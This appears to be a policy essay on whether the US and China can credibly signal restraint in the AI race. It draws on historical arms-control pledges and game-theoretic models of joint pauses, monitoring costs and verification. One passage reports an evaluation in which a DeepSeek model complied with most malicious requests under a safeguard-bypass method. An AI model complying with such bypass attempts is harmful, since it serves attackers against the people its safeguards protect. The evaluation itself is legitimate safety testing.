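On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, limit its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. He asked Moscow for nothing in return. The army had destroyed the stocks by 1973, and part of its biological weapons centre at Fort Detrick became a cancer research laboratory.

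The gesture seemed to work. The Soviet Union had insisted on negotiating over chemical and biological weapons together, but it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons in March 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their own programme, largely through Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

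Ken Alibek, who became deputy director of Biopreparat, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret weapons effort. If he was right, US intelligence undid the signal Nixon had sent.

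The signal also required little sacrifice from the United States. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, so even a hostile government might have given them up. The treaty had no inspection system. It is hard to say how much better a signal requiring more sacrifice would have worked, because the Soviet programme had its own momentum.

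The American pledge on anti-satellite weapons had a clearer effect, though mostly on countries other than the ones Washington worried about. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of this kind. More than thirty states, most of them American allies or partners, made the same pledge. In December that year the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against.

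Anyone with good radar can check whether a country has kept its promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests, but the United States gave up very little by making that promise. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and it kept the kind of missile it had used. Russia and China wanted a treaty against weapons in space and could object that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves. An American pledge to test AI models before release might likewise attract countries that already wanted to test their models without impressing Beijing.

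### How China read the American slowdown debate

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should develop AI more slowly. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China, stop smugglers and limit Chinese use of computing power in foreign data centres. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026).

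Beijing replied to the Anthropic CEO's remarks within two days. The Foreign Ministry accused him of "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press article *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times said his remarks were "packed with containment provisions", ABC News reported.

Chinese suspicion of the essay had some basis. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article that relied on a Reuters report. A government determined to win could accept a slowdown on those terms, particularly if it could also deny its rival chips. The proposal was therefore a weak signal of restraint, whatever Amodei's motives. CSET warns that several signals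 sent at once can contradict each other, and the essay signaled both restraint and an intent to stay ahead.

The chip controls probably also made the plan acceptable in Washington. Slowing the follower lengthens the time that the leader can pause without losing its lead, which counters the argument that a mandate would give China the lead. So the provisions that would help a slowdown pass at home make it look hostile abroad. Without them, Amodei would have had little to say to legislators who feared being overtaken.

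In Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University says that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in technological advantages. He also criticizes American policymakers who resist regulation for fear of China, and argues that containment is crowding out safety. On this view, an American refusal to slow down is containment, and an offer to slow down may be too. A rival that interprets both choices the same way learns nothing from either, so its belief stays at 0.40.

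Amodei is not a government official, but that may matter little in China. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. They treated the company's success as an extension of American state power. Chinese engineers have also expressed distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) recounts that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog the day after the essay appeared that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He also said that the "cruel arms race" left him no choice but to join it, since other companies would continue if he stopped. His reasoning resembles that of a player in a trust game, though he was describing competition between companies.

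Public statements may not match what Chinese officials believe. State media critics attacked the essay two days after it appeared, when they had strong reason to posture for a domestic audience before Xi's visit to Washington. The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI.

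### How Americans read Chinese rules

American firms and officials are just as sceptical of China. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) said that Chinese researchers were increasingly concerned about safety, but that Chinese laboratories' safety practices still lagged behind those of American laboratories. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic concluded that the prospects for engaging China on safety are best when the United States has a large lead.

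Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the test results are hard to dismiss. They cover the practices of Chinese firms rather than the requirements of Chinese law. Several firms have since published fuller safety reports. Thorbecke adds that Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie has said self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation. Washington could read this as real concern or as an attempt to slow the leader, in the same way that Beijing read Amodei.

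Washington can learn little from China's binding AI rules about Beijing's attitude to loss of control. The Party wants to control what chatbots say whether or not it intends to race. If a government that intends to race and one that doesn't would each adopt the rules 95 percent of the time, their adoption should not change an American official's belief about which kind China has. The planned AI law could be more informative if it imposed a cap on training or outside tests for loss of control on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Censorship requires neither, so the government would be accepting a disadvantage that its usual motives don't explain.

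Publishing safety failures might be a better signal for both countries. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, observes that a laboratory that reports a safety failure helps everyone but bears the burden alone, and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. A government that requires its firms to publish such failures accepts that burden for all of them. Zhang and Du argue that the two countries could cooperate on AI incidents without trusting each other or slowing down. Meanwhile, the reports would give each side some evidence about the other.

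### A chip must be reversible and a signal must not be

A safety mandate can convince a rival government of restraint only if it is hard to repeal. If repeal is easy, a government that intends to race can adopt the mandate, wait until its rival slows down and then repeal it. It will then adopt the mandate as often as a restrained government does, so the rival can't use adoption to tell them apart. But a government that wants to trade its mandate for a concession must be able to withdraw it. A statute that Congress could hardly repeal is therefore a better signal than an executive order but a worse bargaining chip.

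The conflict is partly about what the signal should show. A mandate that no one could withdraw would show that a government will hold back even if its rival races. In the race model, holding back against a racing rival makes sense only when C is above 8.86, and the rival would take advantage of it. A government in the trust game needs to show only that it will hold back as long as its rival does.

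A conditional mandate, like the one the AI Futures Project proposes, could work as a signal to a rival government if a statute fixed the conditions in advance. But if the president alone can decide that the rival has broken them, the mandate is little better than an executive order.

A financial penalty is another possibility. Patell and Guest consider escrow, in which a country would hand over assets that it forfeits if it breaks its commitment and recovers if it keeps it. They have in mind a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but the idea can be tried on a mandate in the race model. Suppose a government loses a deposit worth 0.1 if it repeals its mandate and races:

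| Government | Rival pauses: keep | Rival pauses: repeal | Rival races: keep | Rival races: repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing (C = 1) | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Restrained (C = 3) | 0.500 | 0.227 | −0.185 | −0.125 |

With the deposit, both governments keep the mandate if the rival pauses and repeal it if the rival races. In the example, any deposit between about 0.07 and 0.16 is enough to produce this result. A smaller deposit would not stop the racing government from exploiting its rival, and a larger one would make the restrained government's threat to repeal unbelievable.

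The difficulty is the size of the deposit. If a safe win in the race were worth ten trillion dollars, a deposit of 0.1 of that value would be one trillion, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree on someone to hold it. Patell and Guest accept that even large material costs may not be enough to restrain an aggressive state whose prize is overwhelming power. Repealing a statute is public, so a state that did so would forfeit its deposit, but it could run a secret programme without repealing the statute and keep the deposit.

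## When matching rules in two countries can hold

Two countries that pause together can hold the pause far longer than a leader that pauses alone. In Gan's takeoff model, a leader that pauses alone must restart after 12 months, when the follower catches up, and the worldwide probability of catastrophe is 29 percent. If both countries pause their frontier firms and continue safety research, the probability is 27 percent with a 12-month pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36. These figures again assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff. If the follower also completes its takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 79 percent even with a 24-month joint pause.

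Nearly all the benefit of pausing together therefore comes from the extra length, and a long pause gives each government more time to cheat.

### The price of deterring a secret advance

Gan uses a game to find when a joint pause is worth keeping. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, an open race follows. If it accepts, each government pays for the monitoring and then either pauses or secretly advances.

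Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two expect to share equally unless one advances undetected. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly while the other pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
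| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0. With monitoring, inspectors may find a secret advance while the other country still has time to respond. If they do, that country restarts its own program, and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the country would get only 0.6 by waiting.

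A government that cheats therefore gets 3.2 if it isn't discovered in time and 1.0 if it is. Complying, at 2.5, is at least as good if the chance of timely discovery is 32 percent or more. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond, which is the time the follower needs to catch up. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a secret program has a 32 percent chance of finding it within those 12 months.

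Neither government will pay more for monitoring than the pause is worth to it, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring costs 27 times the expected number of discoveries per month, so the most either will pay for is 1.5/27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.89 months to have a 32 percent chance of finding a secret program. If the response time is any shorter, the monitoring that would deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

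If the risk from a lone secret advance were 35 percent instead of 20 percent, cheating would yield only 2.45, and a country that expected the other to pause would pause too, even without monitoring. The two countries would then be in the trust game.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Firms keep adding chips during a pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later begins from the same capability with more compute, so it catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries doesn't change.

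| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value of the pause falls to 1.0, the value of an open race, at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither government would pay for it. Gan calls this the agreement's clock. Small changes in the assumptions move the date a long way:

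| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Both countries do the leader's amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's initial progress, not 81 | 8.0 |
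| Diffusion supplies 41 percent | 2.5 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In the takeoff model, it cuts the risk of a 36-month joint pause by about a third. In the game, that reduction lowers the risk when both pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of pausing to 2.6. This makes cheating less attractive, and both governments will pay for more monitoring.

The diffusion figures show that rivals find a pause harder to keep when they are similar. If Chinese firms do most of their own research, the case is weaker for both a joint pause and a unilateral American mandate.

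Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the game's risks are milder than those in his own takeoff model. In that model, the risk is 2.3 percent for a 36-month joint pause and 80 percent for a race. At those risks, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually raises the chance of surviving a race, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With these figures, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

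He also assumes that passing the paused leader is decisive, even if the lead is temporary. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start while the leader pauses for all 36 months does get ahead, but the leader still completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6. So the follower gains nothing if only finishing first matters.

### Rivals that see each other's progress late

In Gan's model, inspectors either find a secret program in time or they don't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead assume that each side sees the other's progress after a fixed lag. They model two profit-maximizing firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed of development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' maximum speed, and a disaster can end both firms' profits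 only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

A firm's new models stay hidden until it deploys them. If it secretly switches from pacing to full speed, it builds a lead until its rival sees the new models and starts to race, too late to erase that lead. Whether cheating benefits the firm depends on the risk of disaster.

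The formulas give exact limits on the lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50 percent and lowers its rival's at 45 percent, and that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk is the same however far ahead of safety knowledge a firm gets, the limits are:

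| Yearly risk while ahead of safety knowledge | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | none |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | any lag |

Firms with enough fear can thus pace themselves with much less verification, while for firms with little fear even instant transparency doesn't help. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. A government might be easier to restrain than these firms because it would also count the harm to its citizens, but it might be harder to restrain if it valued military advantage more than a firm values profit.

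Faster detection can even do harm. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop only permanently and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both firms may stop immediately, but somewhat faster detection can rule out that outcome, because each firm would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Even faster detection makes the outcome possible again.

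A government that cannot restrain its own firms looks to its rival much like one that never stops racing, even if its leaders sincerely want to stop.

### A government that cheats and one that cannot deliver

Gan's game leaves out domestic politics, so a government that accepts a pause can always carry it out. The game therefore covers what Putnam called voluntary defection, or cheating, but not involuntary defection, in which a government cannot deliver at home. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan, for instance, could not keep his promise to President Nixon about textiles. At Bonn in 1978 the negotiators worried much more about delivery than about cheating. Putnam writes that they assumed of each other, "He will do what he has promised", provided that the promise was clear and within the leader's power.

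The threat to restart can deter only a government that has a choice, not one whose legislature has voted the mandate down or whose regulator has lost control of a firm. If a firm is cheating both governments, they need to find its program. A 90 percent chance of finding it within 12 months would require a detection rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times what either country in Gan's example would pay for.

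No inspector is needed to detect a mandate's public collapse, but the risk of collapse still makes the agreement less valuable. Suppose we add to Gan's game a one in five chance that politics in either country will openly end the pause during a review period, after which both race. The gain from pausing falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so each government will buy less monitoring, and the shortest workable response time rises from 6.9 to 8.6 months. The latest point at which the pause can hold moves up from month 18.9 to about month 12. If the chance of collapse is above about 43 percent, the pause cannot hold even at the start.

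An election is the most obvious danger on the American side. Any five-year pause would include at least one presidential election, and a new president could revoke a mandate made by executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had better inspections than any AI agreement is likely to have at first, and international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments when Trump withdrew in 2018. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could leave without a vote.

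A frontier firm could also ask a court to suspend a mandate. The two rulings on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic show how hard it is for a foreign government to predict what American judges will do. Lobbying is slower, but the largest banks used it to weaken bank rules without getting them repealed.

Weak enforcement is the hardest of these to interpret. Trump paused enforcement of the anti-bribery law in 2025, but the statute stayed in force. A government that wanted to escape a pause on AI could do the same, or cut the inspectors' budget, or defend the mandate badly in court, and then blame domestic politics. Putnam expected negotiators to present voluntary defection as involuntary in this way, though the damage to their reputations would limit how often they did it.

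Many people can block a mandate in Washington, so Beijing should worry most about involuntary defection, in which the US government wants to keep its commitment but is blocked at home. Few people can block a mandate in Beijing, so Washington should worry most about voluntary defection, in which the Chinese government chooses to break its commitment.

An agreement can protect the other side from both by requiring notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required six months' notice of withdrawal, which the United States gave in December 2001. Six months would use up half the initial catch-up time in Gan's example, but the other country would spend those months preparing to restart.

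### Domestic audits as evidence for a foreign government

The auditors who enforce a mandate at home collect much of the evidence that a foreign government would want. The domestic rules that the AI Futures Project proposes already depend on auditors inside the firms. Fudenberg and Koh similarly suggest having staff from METR, which evaluates frontier models, work inside a firm and report on its models before deployment. The firm's rival would then learn of its progress sooner, and pacing could hold in more cases.

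Domestic audits could also make an international agreement cheaper, because a government that already pays auditors to enforce its own mandate should have to spend less to convince a foreign government that it is complying. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to the pause. This saving may be the best reason to think that domestic rules help bring about a common rule.

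Matching rules are harder to verify between countries because a domestic auditor has to catch a firm that deceives its government, while a foreign government also has to worry that the firm and its government are cheating together. For example, no domestic auditor would inspect a data center that the government was hiding. The AI Futures Project thinks software checks would probably be enough at home, because firms are unlikely to tamper physically with their own data centers, though a state might. For an international agreement, the project therefore wants hardware such as network taps, which record the data passing between machines.

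*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine narrow-purpose hardware in ordinary data centers with a shared data center that both sides had checked and that could test claims without exposing private data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to start building a fully verifiable data center now and to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It says this would keep options open, since it thinks the government does not yet know enough to decide on a slowdown.

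Gan's monitoring cost includes only resources, not the secrets inspectors might take home. Losing those secrets could matter more to a government whose security officials have a say in ratification.

### Agreement first or domestic rules first

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario of the course it recommends, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

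Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones, and move them all to licensed data centers that each side could audit. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together. Each country would still regulate its own firms, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

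Plan A addresses Gan's clock. Each country could destroy the chips the other had added since the agreement, either with kill switches or because the new data centers would be in third countries. A government that openly broke the agreement would then lose the extra compute that had made a breakout faster.

Plan A also projects low verification costs. The interview summary puts the first hardware at under ten billion dollars, and later costs at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up 57 percent of the gain from cooperation on the first day. If Plan A's estimate is closer to the truth, matching rules would hold for much longer.

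By August the AI Futures Project had concluded that it might be better to start with domestic regulation and expand from there. The US government could impose a domestic slowdown almost immediately, but an agreement needs China's consent, and the verification hardware would take at least a year or two. The group's members want strict limits in force by the time AI fully automates coding, and their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. If the earlier forecasts are right, waiting for an agreement would probably bring the limits too late. Starting with domestic rules would also teach the United States how to run them, and China might copy them.

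However, domestic rules could shrink a country's lead until it is too late for an agreement. Suppose the United States limits capability research to 5 percent of compute and requires 25 percent for safety, while China races. In Gan's simulation, the United States keeps its lead, but the time China would need to catch up falls as low as 4.5 months. At the assumed cost of monitoring, a joint pause can begin only if that time is at least 6.89 months, so by then it would be too late to agree to one. If domestic audits had halved the monitoring cost, the minimum would be 3.45 months and a pause could still begin, though it would not hold for long. On these numbers, the case for adopting domestic rules before an agreement depends on building the audits early and opening talks before the gap has narrowed.

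Critics of Plan A doubt that verification is the main difficulty. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as leaders and relative power change. The Iran deal supports his argument. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how each side could see and destroy the other's compute but includes almost nothing on how the two would make decisions together. They would have to decide when to raise the capability ceiling, and a disagreement could end the agreement even if neither side had cheated.

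Plan A shares some of this pessimism. Astral Codex Ten cites the New START nuclear treaty, which lapsed in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023, as a reason to keep the pause no longer than necessary.

### Chips in exchange for certified rules

A government could also make access to chips depend on regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that only countries with certified frontier AI regulation should be able to import the most advanced chips. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would harmonize national rules and monitor compliance. Within each country, a firm that refused oversight could not get enough chips to train a frontier model.

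This arrangement would change domestic politics as well as foreign incentives. A firm that would lose its chip supply if its government repealed the mandate has a reason to lobby against repeal. Involuntary defection should become less likely, because the people best placed to break the mandate would bear the consequences directly.

A country's AI rules can disappear quickly. In September 2024, Belfield started from the claim that frontier AI regulation had become US government policy. Four months later, Trump revoked the Biden order on which that policy largely rested.

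The scheme would also have limited influence on China, which has shown little interest in the American chips it is already allowed to buy. It would work better on other countries that import chips for large data centers, where a firm might otherwise move its training to escape an American or Chinese mandate.
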